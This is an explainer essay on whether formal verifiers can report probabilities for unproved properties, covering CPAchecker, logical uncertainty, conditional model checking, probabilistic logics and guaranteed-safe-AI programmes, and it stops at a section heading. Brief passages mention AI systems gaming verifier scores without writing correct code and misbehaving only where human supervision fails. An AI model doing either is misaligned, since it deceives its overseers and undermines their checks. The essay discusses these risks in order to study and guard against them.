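# Combining proof and probability in formal verification: can a verifier report how likely an unproved property is to hold?

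## What a verifier reports and what a probability could add

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program or a piece of hardware behaves as its designers intended. Testing checks a program on only some of its inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. Engineers use formal verification where a failure would be expensive or dangerous. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, from the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies), cites one well-known success, seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers checked it mathematically against a formal specification.

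Many verification attempts find neither a proof nor an error, and the tool reports "unknown". The engineer may have used hours of computing time and learned little. This raises the question of whether the tool could report something more useful, such as a justified probability that the program is correct.

### Properties, proofs and verdicts

A property is a precise true-or-false statement about a program, such as "no input triggers an error". A specification is the property or properties that the engineers want the program to have, written in a language precise enough for a machine to process. A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a property, or that checks a proof someone else supplies. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true in the formal model, which is the mathematical description of the program and the machine that runs it.

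*Software Verification with CPACHECKER 3.0* (Baier, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) introduces CPAchecker, an open-source verifier for C programs, with an example program of about a dozen lines. The program takes two arbitrary whole numbers, n and x, and sets y to n − x. As long as x is larger than y, a loop subtracts one from x and adds one to y. At the end of each pass, the program compares x + y with n and triggers an error if they differ. The property to verify is that this error never happens.

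On a 32-bit machine, each of the two numbers can take 2³² values, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs. A computer that tried a billion pairs every second would need more than 580 years to try them all. The proof needs two steps. Before the loop starts, x + y equals n, because the program has just set y to n − x. Each pass then subtracts one from x and adds one to y, so the sum doesn't change. A statement that remains true through every pass of a loop, like x + y = n, is called a loop invariant, and finding a suitable one is often the hard part of a verifier's job.

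CPAchecker returns one of three verdicts. TRUE means it has proved that the program satisfies the specification. In its default configuration, it returns TRUE for the program above. FALSE means it has proved that the program violates the specification. Baier and colleagues provide a faulty variant of the program, in which an error occurs whenever x is smaller than y at the end of a pass. With n = 3 and x = 2, y starts at 1, a single pass changes x to 1 and y to 2, and the error occurs. This one input is enough to disprove the property. UNKNOWN means CPAchecker could not decide with the resources and configuration it had.

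A TRUE verdict applies only to the model, and CPAchecker's model assumes a particular kind of machine and operating system. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* describes the general form of such a theorem as a conditional in which the behaviour satisfies certain requirements if the environment satisfies certain assumptions. The assumptions may be false in the real world, or the requirements may fail to capture what people wanted. The verifier is also a program and may contain mistakes, as may any program used to verify it. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) concludes from this regress that software is only ever "probabilistically verifiable". That is a fair reason to be less than fully confident in a TRUE verdict, but it would apply equally if verifiers never returned UNKNOWN, so it does not solve the problem of unresolved properties.

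### Why "unknown" is unavoidable

Part of the reason is that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the run will eventually stop, as Alan Turing proved in 1936. Finding errors is at least as hard. If a program cannot trigger an error itself and we add a line at the end that triggers one, the error occurs exactly when the original program stops. A verifier that always gave a correct TRUE or FALSE would therefore also solve Turing's problem, so a sound verifier has to run forever on some programs or stop without answering TRUE or FALSE.

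Real computers have finite memory, so a verifier could in principle check all of their possible states. This helps little in practice because each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states. Most of the configurations that come with CPAchecker stop after 900 seconds.

Often the cause is simply that the method does not suit the program. One of CPAchecker's analyses keeps track of a range of possible values for each variable. It is fast, but separate ranges for x and y do not record that their sum stays at n, and Baier and colleagues report that this analysis returns UNKNOWN for the correct program above. It also returns UNKNOWN for the faulty variant, so an engineer who saw only the verdicts would have no reason to prefer one program to the other. Another method, symbolic execution, replaces the inputs with symbols and carries formulas through the program. It never finishes on the correct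 program, because every pass of the loop makes the formulas longer.

Some UNKNOWN verdicts omit much of what the verifier established. Bounded model checking examines all runs in which the loops iterate at most a set number of times. If it finds no error but the loops could run longer, CPAchecker returns UNKNOWN, even though it has proved that no error occurs within that bound. CPAchecker can also write out the invariants it found before giving up. *Verification Coverage* (2017) notes that many systems remain intractable for full verification, and proposes a measure of how much an incomplete attempt has covered, modeled on the coverage figures that testers already use. It leaves to future work the question of whether higher coverage goes with higher reliability, which an engineer with an UNKNOWN verdict would want to know.

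### A program with 65,536 open cases

Suppose a program takes a 20-bit input, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. The program contains no randomness, and every run finishes. The property to verify is that no input triggers an error.

Suppose a verifier proves that the error cannot occur if at least one of the first four bits is 0. The proof covers fifteen of the sixteen combinations of those bits, or 983,040 inputs. When all four bits are 1, the program runs code that the verifier cannot analyse in the time available. That leaves 65,536 inputs unresolved, so the verifier reports UNKNOWN for the property as a whole.

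(An ordinary computer could simply run the remaining cases, so nobody would need a probability here. The example is small to keep the arithmetic easy. With the 2⁶⁴ pairs of the CPAchecker program, one sixteenth would still be more than a billion billion cases.)

Whether any input to this program fails is a different question from how often a random input fails.

Let k be the number of inputs that fail. The verifier has shown only that k is between 0 and 65,536. If every input is equally likely, the failure probability, which is the chance that a randomly drawn input violates the property, is k divided by 1,048,576, so it is at most 1/16, or 6.25%. This bound is proven without guessing about the code that the verifier could not analyse, but it depends on the assumption that inputs are equally likely. If most users send strings that begin with four 1s, the failure probability could be far higher.

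The proof does not settle whether any input fails. If k = 1, the property is false, even though the failure probability is below one in a million. Whether this matters depends on how the program is used. A service that handled a million random inputs a day would receive the one failing input about once a day, and an attacker who knew that input could send it at any time.

The proof covers 15/16 of the inputs. How likely the rest are to be free of errors depends on the code that handles them. That code could be a near copy of code the verifier has already dealt with, or a special case that nobody has looked at in years, and the fraction would be the same. The fraction therefore doesn't mean that the property is about 94% likely to hold.

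### Four things that people call probability

Part of the difficulty in discussing this is that "probability" already has several uses in verification.

One source of probability is randomness inside the system. Some programs make random choices, and some models include components that break down at random. A property of such a system can itself include a probability, such as "the system loses a request with probability below 0.01". The property is still either true or false of the model, and a verifier can prove it. If the 20-bit program tossed a fair coin on every input beginning with four 1s, and failed on heads, a verifier could prove, with no uncertainty about the code, that the chance of failure on such an input is exactly one half.

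The failure probability from the last section is different. The program can be entirely deterministic, with all the randomness in the choice of input. This probability doesn't depend on what anyone knows, and someone with enough time could find it by counting the inputs that fail.

A statistical test can report a confidence level. Suppose an engineer runs a program on 2,995 randomly drawn inputs and sees no failure. The engineer can then claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1%, because if it were 0.1% or more, a run of 2,995 inputs without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. The 95% measures the reliability of the procedure, not the probability that this particular program's failure probability is below 0.1%. It is even weaker evidence about whether the program has any failing input, since if exactly one of about a million possible inputs fails, the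 test will still find no failure 99.7% of the time.

Verification tools can combine these uses. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (2021) presents VERACITY, a procedure for systems whose requirements concern probabilities or other measurable quantities, and some of whose behaviour engineers can learn only by observation. For each quantity, VERACITY computes an interval at a chosen confidence level. The interval for a probability runs from 0 to 1 before any observations and narrows as they accumulate. VERACITY accepts the requirement at, say, the 95% level once every value in the interval meets the required limit. That 95% reflects uncertainty from sampling, which is separate from the randomness in the system that the requirement describes.

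None of this gives an engineer with an UNKNOWN verdict a measure of how strongly to believe that no input fails. Nothing here is random, because the code determines the answer and the engineer has the code. A probability for this claim would have to express belief about a fixed logical fact.

### Logical uncertainty

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Bloom and Demski, in *Logical Uncertainty*, give the example of the googolth digit of pi (a googol is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros). Most people would say the probability that it is odd is one half, though the definition of pi determines the digit and a finite computation would find it.

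Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that takes in a ball and drops it into one of two chutes. Someone who does not know which machine is in the box has ordinary uncertainty, which probability theory handles well. But someone with the machine's complete plans may still be unable to work out which chute the ball will drop into. The engineer with the 20-bit program is in the second position.

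Standard probability theory cannot represent that second person because it assumes logical omniscience, which means that a reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs. To judge how well a hypothesis fits the evidence, a reasoner has to know what the hypothesis implies. The assumption is easy to miss because textbook examples make those implications obvious.

Bloom and Demski use a bet to show that simply dropping the assumption causes trouble. Suppose I offer someone a bet on the googolth digit, and they give each answer a probability of one half. One of the two answers is false, and in classical logic anything follows from a falsehood, including that the bet pays a billion dollars. So the bet has a 50% chance of paying a billion dollars and must be worth at least 500 million. This is absurd, but every step uses a rule that works well in other settings. A theory of logical uncertainty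 needs rules for reasoning about a possibility that may turn out to be contradictory without accepting everything that would follow from the contradiction.

It is natural to require such probabilities to be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability and respect all logical relations between sentences. If the 65,536 unresolved inputs are split into two halves, "no unresolved input fails" implies "no input in the first half fails", so the first statement cannot be more probable than the second. The probabilities of "some input fails" and "no input fails" must also add up to 1. Soares and Fallenstein give the usual formal version, in which a coherent assignment corresponds to a probability distribution over complete, consistent theories. A complete theory marks every sentence in the language as true or false.

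Full coherence again requires logical omniscience, which rules out the in-between probability the engineer was hoping for. Since every run of the 20-bit program finishes, a long enough calculation will prove either that some input fails or that none does. Every consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic must agree with that calculation. A fully coherent reasoner who accepts arithmetic therefore gives the property a probability of exactly 0 or 1, even before anyone has done the calculation.

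Soares and Fallenstein accept that a reasoner with limited deductive ability cannot be fully coherent. As an approximation, they suggest that the reasoner consider any assignment of truth values that looks consistent so far and discard it if a contradiction appears. Later proposals for what a limited reasoner can aim for include logical induction, which adjusts probabilities as proofs arrive, and heuristic estimators, which return best guesses from incomplete arguments.

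The other demand is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match frequencies. If a calibrated verifier gives many claims a probability of 90%, about 90% of them are true. Calibration differs from coherence, because a set of probabilities can respect every logical relation that anyone has noticed and still be far too high for real software. Calibration is also a feature of a whole record of claims, since one property of one program has no frequency. A calibrated verifier can still be unhelpful. If 80% of the unresolved properties in some collection are true, a tool that prints "80%" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help an engineer decide which programs to examine first.

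### Who has asked for proof and probability together

Researchers have included formal verification and logical uncertainty in the same lists of research topics for some time, usually under separate headings. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* defines verification as methods that yield "high confidence" that a system will satisfy formal constraints. This definition seems to leave room for probabilities, but the verification section mostly discusses proof, along with statistical bounds for learning systems that it warns require prohibitively large samples. The survey places reasoning about the uncertain results of deterministic computations among the open problems in the foundations of reasoning. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) also separates the topics, listing logical uncertainty under "Foundations" and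 formal software verification under "Verification". The institute asked for work on both, but not for a single verifier that would combine them.

Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), comes closer. It leaves out program verification because an active community already studies it. But they list "the effects of running a piece of software" among the things an agent must reason about under logical uncertainty, and they expect that high-stakes decisions may require something like formal verification even if most reasoning is looser. They split the problem of assigning probabilities to sentences into two questions: how a limited reasoner can approximate a distribution over complete theories, and which probabilities it should start from before it has proved much.

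More recent proposals would let verifiers report probabilities as well as proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes AI systems that would come with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee could be a proof, a bound on a probability, or, when nobody can find a proof, an estimate that converges on an upper bound for the probability of harm as computing resources grow. *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), a programme document from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), widened its scope beyond sound bounds to include estimates with "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees", provided that they incorporate adversarial training. These proposals bring proof and probability closer together, but an asymptotic guarantee does not by itself limit how wrong an estimate may be when an engineer has to decide whether to ship.

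The most direct request comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the research agenda of its Alignment Project, calls for "logical systems that combine formal verification with probabilistic reasoning". The open questions it lists range widely:

- Which tools could help people turn claims in ordinary language into formal ones step by step, along with the unstated deductions between them?
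- Which formalisms could break an AI model's written reasoning into separate propositions and still express enough?
- How could probability estimates at different levels of abstraction stay coherent with one another?
- Which mathematical frameworks could support sound reasoning under logical uncertainty, without logical omniscience? Here UK AISI wants candidates that go beyond Heyting algebras, which are systems of truth values for a logic in which a statement need not count as either true or false.

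Under a separate heading, UK AISI asks for better ways to estimate very low probabilities. Given a machine learning model and a precise description of how its inputs arise, the problem is to estimate how often the output has a particular feature that is too rare for random sampling to detect. UK AISI takes this problem from Wu and Hilton (2025), and is concerned about AI systems that might misbehave only in the rare cases where human supervision will fail. For the 20-bit program, the corresponding problem is to estimate how often a random input fails, whereas the request for new logical frameworks is about whether any input fails at all.

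## The view that a verifier should report only what it has proved

For the engineer with an UNKNOWN verdict, the most conservative option is a more detailed report of what the verifier has proved, with no estimate of how likely the rest is to hold. Unlike such an estimate, a theorem does not depend on anyone's prior, the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence. Suppose one engineer expects nine in ten modules of a certain kind to be free of errors, and another expects one in five. They will reach different probabilities after the same partial verification, and the verifier's output cannot show which of them is right. But both have to accept the proof that the 20-bit program is safe whenever at least one of the first four bits is 0.

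Theorems can also be combined without losing certainty. If a verifier proves a hundred components correct under the conditions in which the system uses them, the whole system is correct. But if each component has a 99% probability of being correct, the probability that all hundred are correct depends on how their faults are related. It is about 37% if faults are independent, 99% if they only occur together, and zero if exactly one component is faulty and each is equally likely to be the faulty one.

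A more recent argument concerns code that AI systems write. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then director of the Safeguarded AI programme, argues that feedback from a proof checker is harder for an AI system to game than feedback from tests, because a proof has to cover every case. If a verifier reported probabilities, such a system would have another score to raise, and it might be able to raise it without writing correct code.

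### Reporting partial progress exactly

A verifier that reports only what it has proved can still report partial results. In 2012, Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues proposed conditional model checking, in which a model checker (a verifier that systematically explores a program's possible states) returns a condition under which the program is safe.

*Model Checker Execution Reports* (Castaño, Braberman and colleagues, 2016) reproduces an example from that work. A program receives an arbitrary number p. If p is not zero, a loop counts up to a million, and the program then checks that the counter reached a million. If p is zero, the program multiplies 5 by 6 and checks that the result is at least 5. One of CPAchecker's methods, lazy predicate abstraction, handles the long loop easily because it only has to track whether the counter is still below a million. It fails on the multiplication because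 its logic solver treats multiplication as an unknown function, and so cannot rule out that 5 times 6 is less than 5. An ordinary run would end in UNKNOWN, but a conditional model checker can report that the program is safe if p is not zero.

That statement is a theorem, and other tools can use it. For the 20-bit program, the condition is that at least one of the first four bits is 0. A second verifier that handles multiplication can take this condition as input and work only on the remaining branch. Beyer and colleagues tested chains of verifiers that passed on conditions like this, and reported that the chains verified programs that could not be verified before.

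Real conditions are rarely so short. CPAchecker writes them as a graph of the paths it has explored, some of which no actual run may be able to follow. Castaño and colleagues warn that a huge graph may correspond to very few real executions, and a small graph to many. Their execution reports pick out two kinds of path that real runs can follow. A safe cone is an opening sequence of statements after which the verifier has checked every possible continuation. In the example, reading p and finding that it is not zero is a safe cone. A frontier trace is a sequence that ends where the verifier stopped exploring, so it shows the engineer a kind of behaviour that has not been checked.

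Castaño and colleagues tested the idea by running CPAchecker for up to 900 seconds on each of 68 benchmark programs, a mix of hardware models and device drivers. Lazy predicate abstraction left 16 programs unresolved, and another method, which tracks explicit values of variables, left 9. They measured how often they could produce a complete report, meaning one with at least one trace for every program location where some trace ends. For the 16 programs, the better of two ways of generating reports completed 13 lists of safe cones and 13 lists of frontier traces. For the other 9, neither way completed more than 5 lists of either kind.

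Of those 13 completed lists of safe cones, 12 were empty. This happened because CPAchecker explores a program in an order that postpones statements with nothing after them, such as a final "return", so it seldom finishes checking any branch before time runs out.

The frontier traces were more useful. In every program with a complete list, some traces stopped before completing the first pass through the main loop. Yet CPAchecker reported covering over 85% of lines in 11 of the 16 programs. A verifier can visit most lines of a program on some path and still miss most of what the program does. Castaño and colleagues interpreted the traces by hand and call the resulting insights anecdotal. They have not tested whether other engineers would make better decisions with the reports.

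Another way to measure a verifier's progress is to count the statements it has proved safe. *The Gradual Verifier* (Arlt, Rubio-González and colleagues, 2014) presents GraVy, a tool for Java that labels a statement safe if it can never end in an error, strictly unsafe if it always does, possibly unsafe if it might, and unreachable if no run reaches it. In the paper's toy example, a procedure receives an object x, then sets x.a to 1 and x.b to 2, in that order. If the caller passes no object, the first assignment fails. An ordinary verifier reports that failure and stops. GraVy can also report that the second assignment never fails, because a run reaches it only if the first has succeeded.

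GraVy works this out in two passes. The first looks for runs that end normally and marks every step in them. The second does the same for runs that end in an error. Any step still unmarked can never happen. In the toy example, the only unmarked step is the failure of the second assignment.

Arlt and colleagues tried GraVy on four open-source programs, including GraVy itself and Hadoop, a data-processing system with about 210,000 statements. GraVy labelled 81% to 89% of the statements safe, but many of those could never have raised any of the four types of error it checks for. Among the statements that could, it proved 62% to 75% safe. An ordinary verifier built from the same parts could prove only 33% to 41% of whole procedures, and gave a single counterexample for each of the rest. To produce the extra detail, GraVy spent roughly six to ten times as long in the theorem prover, but still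 averaged under 0.4 seconds per procedure.

Arlt and colleagues suggest that the percentage of safe statements may indicate how mature the code is, partly because their own prototype had the lowest score. I don't think their figures support this. If we count only statements that could raise an error, the prototype is level with the best program, at about 75%. Four programs are also too few to establish a correlation.

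GraVy also falls short of this view's standard. It ignores integer overflow and parallel threads, so it has not always proved that a statement it labels "safe" is safe. Arlt and colleagues checked about a hundred statements by hand and found none wrongly labelled safe. But all 61 Hadoop statements that GraVy labelled unreachable or strictly unsafe were mislabelled, because it ignores threads. These are faults of the prototype, and the same method would produce sound labels if it were built on a sound verifier.

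Coverage can also qualify a TRUE verdict. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* describes a technique for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The technique identifies goals that the verifier proved only vacuously, which can happen when no case meets the assumptions. Because a program can satisfy a specification that constrains very little of it, the technique also identifies the parts of the program that the specification leaves unconstrained.

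### What 93.75% coverage proves

The percentage of statements proved safe does not show how often a program fails. A program might have a thousand statements, 999 of them safe, and still fail on every input because of the last one. The percentage of inputs covered by the proof is more informative. In the 20-bit program, the proof covers 93.75% of the inputs, so the failure probability is at most 6.25% if all inputs are equally likely.

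For any other pattern of use, the same proof shows that the failure probability is at most the chance that an input begins with four 1s. If half of all users send such inputs, the bound is 50%. Castaño and colleagues mention earlier attempts to quantify incomplete verification with a usage profile, a description of how likely each input is, and caution that the results can be extremely sensitive to the profile. In this kind of bound, the proof is at least separate from the profile, so anyone who doubts the profile can substitute another and keep the proof.

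To get from here to a probability that no input fails at all, the engineer would have to add something that the verifier has not proved. Suppose she assumes that each unresolved input fails independently with some small probability q. The probability that all 65,536 of them are fine is then (1 − q)^65,536:

| Assumed q | Probability that no input fails |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | about 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 52% |
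| 1 in 10,000 | about 0.1% |

Every row is consistent with 93.75% coverage. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because all 65,536 inputs run through the same unanalysed code and a single mistake there could affect thousands of them.

A supporter of the proof-only view would say that this is why the verifier should not print such a number. I think that is right but incomplete, because the engineer still has to decide whether to ship the program. If the verifier gives her no probability, she will rely on her own rough sense of how such code usually turns out, a prior that nobody has written down or checked. She might instead test the unresolved inputs, which leads to a different view of what verification is for.

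### Theorems about probabilities

A verifier that reports only theorems can still report a probability if it proves a theorem about that probability. Probabilistic model checkers calculate such probabilities from a model that gives the chance of each possible step. Smith, Hsu and Albarghouthi (2018), in *Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability*, note that these tools are mature but mostly need fixed inputs and a finite number of states. They propose a method that proves bounds on probabilities for all inputs at once.

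One of their examples is short enough to follow in full. A program receives a number p between 0 and 1 and tosses a fair coin. On heads, it sets y to true with probability p. On tails, it sets y to true with probability p/2. The claim to prove is that y ends up false, except with probability at most p. By hand, we can add the two ways of failing:

½ × p + ½ × p/2 = ¾p, which is at most p.

The automated method analyzes one path through the program at a time. It bounds the probability of failure by p on the heads path and by p/2 on the tails path. Because the coin cannot land both ways, the larger bound, p, covers both paths, which proves the claim for every value of p. Adding the two bounds would give 1.5p, which is too weak to prove it. The proved bound is still looser than the true figure of ¾p.

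Along a single path, the method adds up the chances of failure at each step. This relies on the union bound, the rule that the probability of "A or B" is never more than the probability of A plus the probability of B. The rule holds however A and B are related, so the proof does not need to assume that failures are independent. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot use the tighter bounds that independence would allow, but they consider the loss of precision worthwhile because it makes the proofs much easier to automate. They applied the method mainly to algorithms that add random noise to data to protect people's privacy, where users want a guarantee that the noisy answer is rarely far from the true one.

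*Towards a Proof System for Probabilistic Dynamic Logic* (Johnsen, Kamburjan and colleagues, 2024) describes a logic for writing such proofs. Its central formula means that after a program runs, some condition holds with probability at least p. Programs can also contain choices with no assigned probabilities, and the bound must hold whichever way those choices are made.

Johnsen and colleagues illustrate this with the Monty Hall game. A host hides a prize behind one of three doors, and a player picks a door at random. The host then opens an empty door that the player did not pick, and the player may switch to the remaining one. Switching wins exactly when the first pick was wrong. Wherever the prize is, a random first pick is wrong with probability 2/3. So we can prove that a player who switches wins with probability at least 2/3, without assuming anything about how the host chooses where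 to hide the prize.

In this logic, every condition holds with probability at least 0 after every program. A verifier can therefore report a true bound before it has proved anything about a program, and each proof may raise that bound. If we treat the 20-bit program as first drawing a random input and then running, the verifier has raised the lower bound on the probability of an error-free run from 0 to 15/16. I find this a more natural way to report partial progress than a bare UNKNOWN. Johnsen and colleagues describe the proof system as work in progress, and it applies only to programs that finish with probability 1.

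However, these bounds can't express partial confidence in a fixed fact. In this logic, "no input fails" has probability 0 or 1, so proving that its probability is at least 0.01 would prove that it is true.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes the most ambitious use of proven bounds, which is to make AI systems safe. In its proposal, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can check. Because the world model includes uncertainty about the world, the verifier can prove a statement about a probability, such as an upper limit on the chance of harm.

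ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to show that this could work in practice. According to its original thesis, published in early 2024, the programme hoped to show that advanced AI could be economically valuable in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

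In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA announced that it had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple had come to expect that ordinary frontier models would soon acquire most of the necessary abilities. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Nora Ammann has since replaced him as director, and he has become a technical advisor.

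Ammann says in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, that the £18 million set aside for machine learning has gone into tools for formal modelling and proof. She adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme now focuses on making society more resilient. One part of the programme develops open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents could use to write models, specifications and proofs, while people inspect the specifications and assumptions. The other part applies these tools, beginning with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

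The planned tools stay close to the proof-only view. They include a database that can require a proof for each new entry, so that any theorem in it is true as long as the proof checker works and its axioms hold. A specification can still contain a probability. Ammann's example is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing.

Critics have focused on the world model. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs are about symbols and apply to the physical world only through models, which will be rough approximations at best for the most serious threats. For instance, to prove that an AI system will never help to make a dangerous molecule, we would need to predict what an arbitrary molecule does in a human body, which biologists are far from being able to do. Even an excellent model needs accurate measurements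 of the starting conditions. A certificate for a physical machine is also of little use to a buyer unless someone inspects the machine and confirms that it matches the model.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who helps maintain a widely used software-testing library, has also objected that models of physical systems are too weak a foundation for such guarantees. The Rowhammer fault in memory chips shows that this can matter even for ordinary computers. A proof about idealised memory might establish that one program can never change another program's memory. But if a program reads the same row of a real memory chip often enough, electrical interference can change values stored in a neighbouring row. The proof is still correct for idealised memory, but it doesn't guarantee that programs on the real chip are protected from each other.

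One reply is that a proof makes its assumptions explicit, so people can monitor them. Ammann's plans include checks during operation that flag observations inconsistent with the model. A certified system might combine a main controller with a monitor and a backup controller that takes over when needed. Monitoring helps when departures from the model are gradual or visible, but it helps less if the first visible sign is the accident or if an attacker exploits something the monitor does not measure.

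Another reply is that the model does not have to be exact. It can allow a range of behaviours, including ones to which nobody can assign a probability, and the proof then has to cover all of them. But the wider the range, the harder it is to prove anything useful. If a model allowed every possible effect of a new molecule, we could not use it to prove that the molecule is safe.

Supporters can also point to practical results. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. This is good evidence that proofs about software can hold on real hardware under determined attack. It is much weaker evidence that proofs about biology or the economy would hold, because no one has models of them as good as our models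 of computers. Ammann also notes that the effort needed for proofs has historically scaled badly with system size, which she expects AI to change.

I think the critics are right about the most ambitious guarantees, but their objections are much weaker for software. Ammann herself writes that in scientific fields where causes are uncertain, the aim of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". Proving that a climate model is consistent does not show that it is correct.

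The objections also show where degrees of belief are still needed. Suppose a verifier proves that, according to the world model, the probability of harm is at most one in a million. If we think there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, we can conclude only that the overall probability of harm is at most about 1%. Almost all of that figure comes from our doubt about the model, which the theorem doesn't address.

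### What a verifier that never errs must leave out

Even within mathematics, a verifier that never makes a mistake has to stay silent about some things that its users can prove. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper for the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC), make this precise. They consider any system that either answers a question or abstains, and define three terms:

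- The system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people trusts the system if they assume that it is accurate, whether because of a proof, a good track record or anything else.
- The system reasons at human level if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

Their main theorem is that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level in these senses. They prove it first for deciding whether a program stops on every input, then extend it to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The extension requires that the system always finishes and that merely running it does not settle the property.

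For the property "this program never triggers an error", the argument starts with a verifier that always finishes and never triggers an error itself. We can write a program that runs this verifier on the program's own code. If the verifier reports that the program never triggers an error, the program triggers one. Otherwise, the program stops without triggering an error.

An accurate verifier can't answer that this program is free of errors, because the program would then trigger one. It can't answer that the program triggers an error either, because the program would then stop without doing so. It therefore has to report UNKNOWN, and the program stops harmlessly. Anyone who assumes that the verifier is accurate can thus prove in a few lines that the program never triggers an error, even though the verifier can't report this.

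A developer could extend the verifier to handle this program. But the extended verifier is a new program, and we can use it in the same way to build another program that it can't handle.

The limit also applies to questions that a finite computation can settle. Panigrahy and Sharan consider whether a program stops within T steps, which anyone could find out by running it for T steps. For every T and every accurate system that uses no randomness, they construct a program with a short proof that it does not stop within T steps. The system must abstain on this program unless it runs for nearly T steps itself. So even when a property has only finitely many cases, like that of the 20-bit program, a person who trusts an accurate verifier may have a shortcut that the verifier lacks.

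This should probably not worry someone who wants verifiers to report only what they have proved, at least in everyday engineering. The constructions need a program that contains or calls the verifier itself. Panigrahy and Sharan stress that their results concern the worst case and that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, more speculatively, that programs that call a general-purpose AI system may become common enough to make such cases plausible.

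The limit in Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem comes from requiring that the system never be wrong. They do not require it to prove its answers, so a verifier that used experience or statistical evidence instead would face the same limit under that requirement. To avoid the limit, a verifier would have to accept some risk of error.

The self-referential program is also a case, though a contrived one, in which an unresolved property has a well-justified probability. If the verifier is accurate, the program never triggers an error. So an engineer who is 99% sure that the verifier is accurate should be at least 99% sure that the program never triggers an error, even though the verdict is UNKNOWN. Her confidence comes from a valid argument with an uncertain premise, and a verifier that reports only theorems cannot express it.

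Panigrahy and Sharan prove a further result for systems that are calibrated in a special sense. Both the system and the programs it judges may behave randomly. If the system answers "halts" with probability p on a program, that program must halt with a probability within 0.25 of p, and this must hold for every program on which the system answers. They show that for any such system that always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 and on which the system always abstains. Calibration in the usual sense concerns a whole record of claims, so the result does not rule out a verifier that is calibrated in that sense on unresolved properties.

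## The view that verification is evidence that software is free of faults

An engineer who is 99% sure that her verifier is accurate can be 99% sure of some conclusions that the verifier cannot prove. Safety assessors, who judge whether a critical system may go into service, have to rely on beliefs of this kind. Bev Littlewood, a reliability researcher at City University in London, and John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, have tried to make these beliefs explicit. On their view, software either contains a fault that could some day cause a failure or it doesn't. An assessor rarely knows which, but she can assign a probability to the software having no such fault, which they call the probability of perfection. A successful verification is a reason to raise that probability.

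### Why testing is not enough

Safety targets for whole systems are usually probabilities. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, explains where the best-known one comes from. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole life of an aircraft type. A fleet of 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each for 33 years accumulates about ten million flight hours. If each of ten subsystems can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 such failures to prevent, so each one may occur no more than about once in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

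Testing cannot confirm a rate that low. As a rule of thumb, it takes about 3N tests without a failure to claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below one in N. Rushby puts the practical limit of such testing at about 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 10,000 demands (occasions on which the software has to act). He later revised this limit to about 10⁻³ in *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software* (2013). He cites a calculation that testing for a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour could take 114,000 years. According to *Certified Control* (2021), self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

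Regulators therefore ask developers for evidence of correctness instead. DO-178B, a set of guidelines for aircraft software, listed 57 objectives for software whose failure would be "major", 65 where it would be "hazardous" and 66 where it would be "catastrophic". Rushby matches these levels to failure rates of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹. The objective added between "hazardous" and "catastrophic" is a stricter form of coverage testing, which seems unlikely to make failures a hundred times rarer by itself. Rushby argues that extra checking makes the assessor more confident that the finished program was already correct, rather than making the program more correct.

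### What a probability of perfection means

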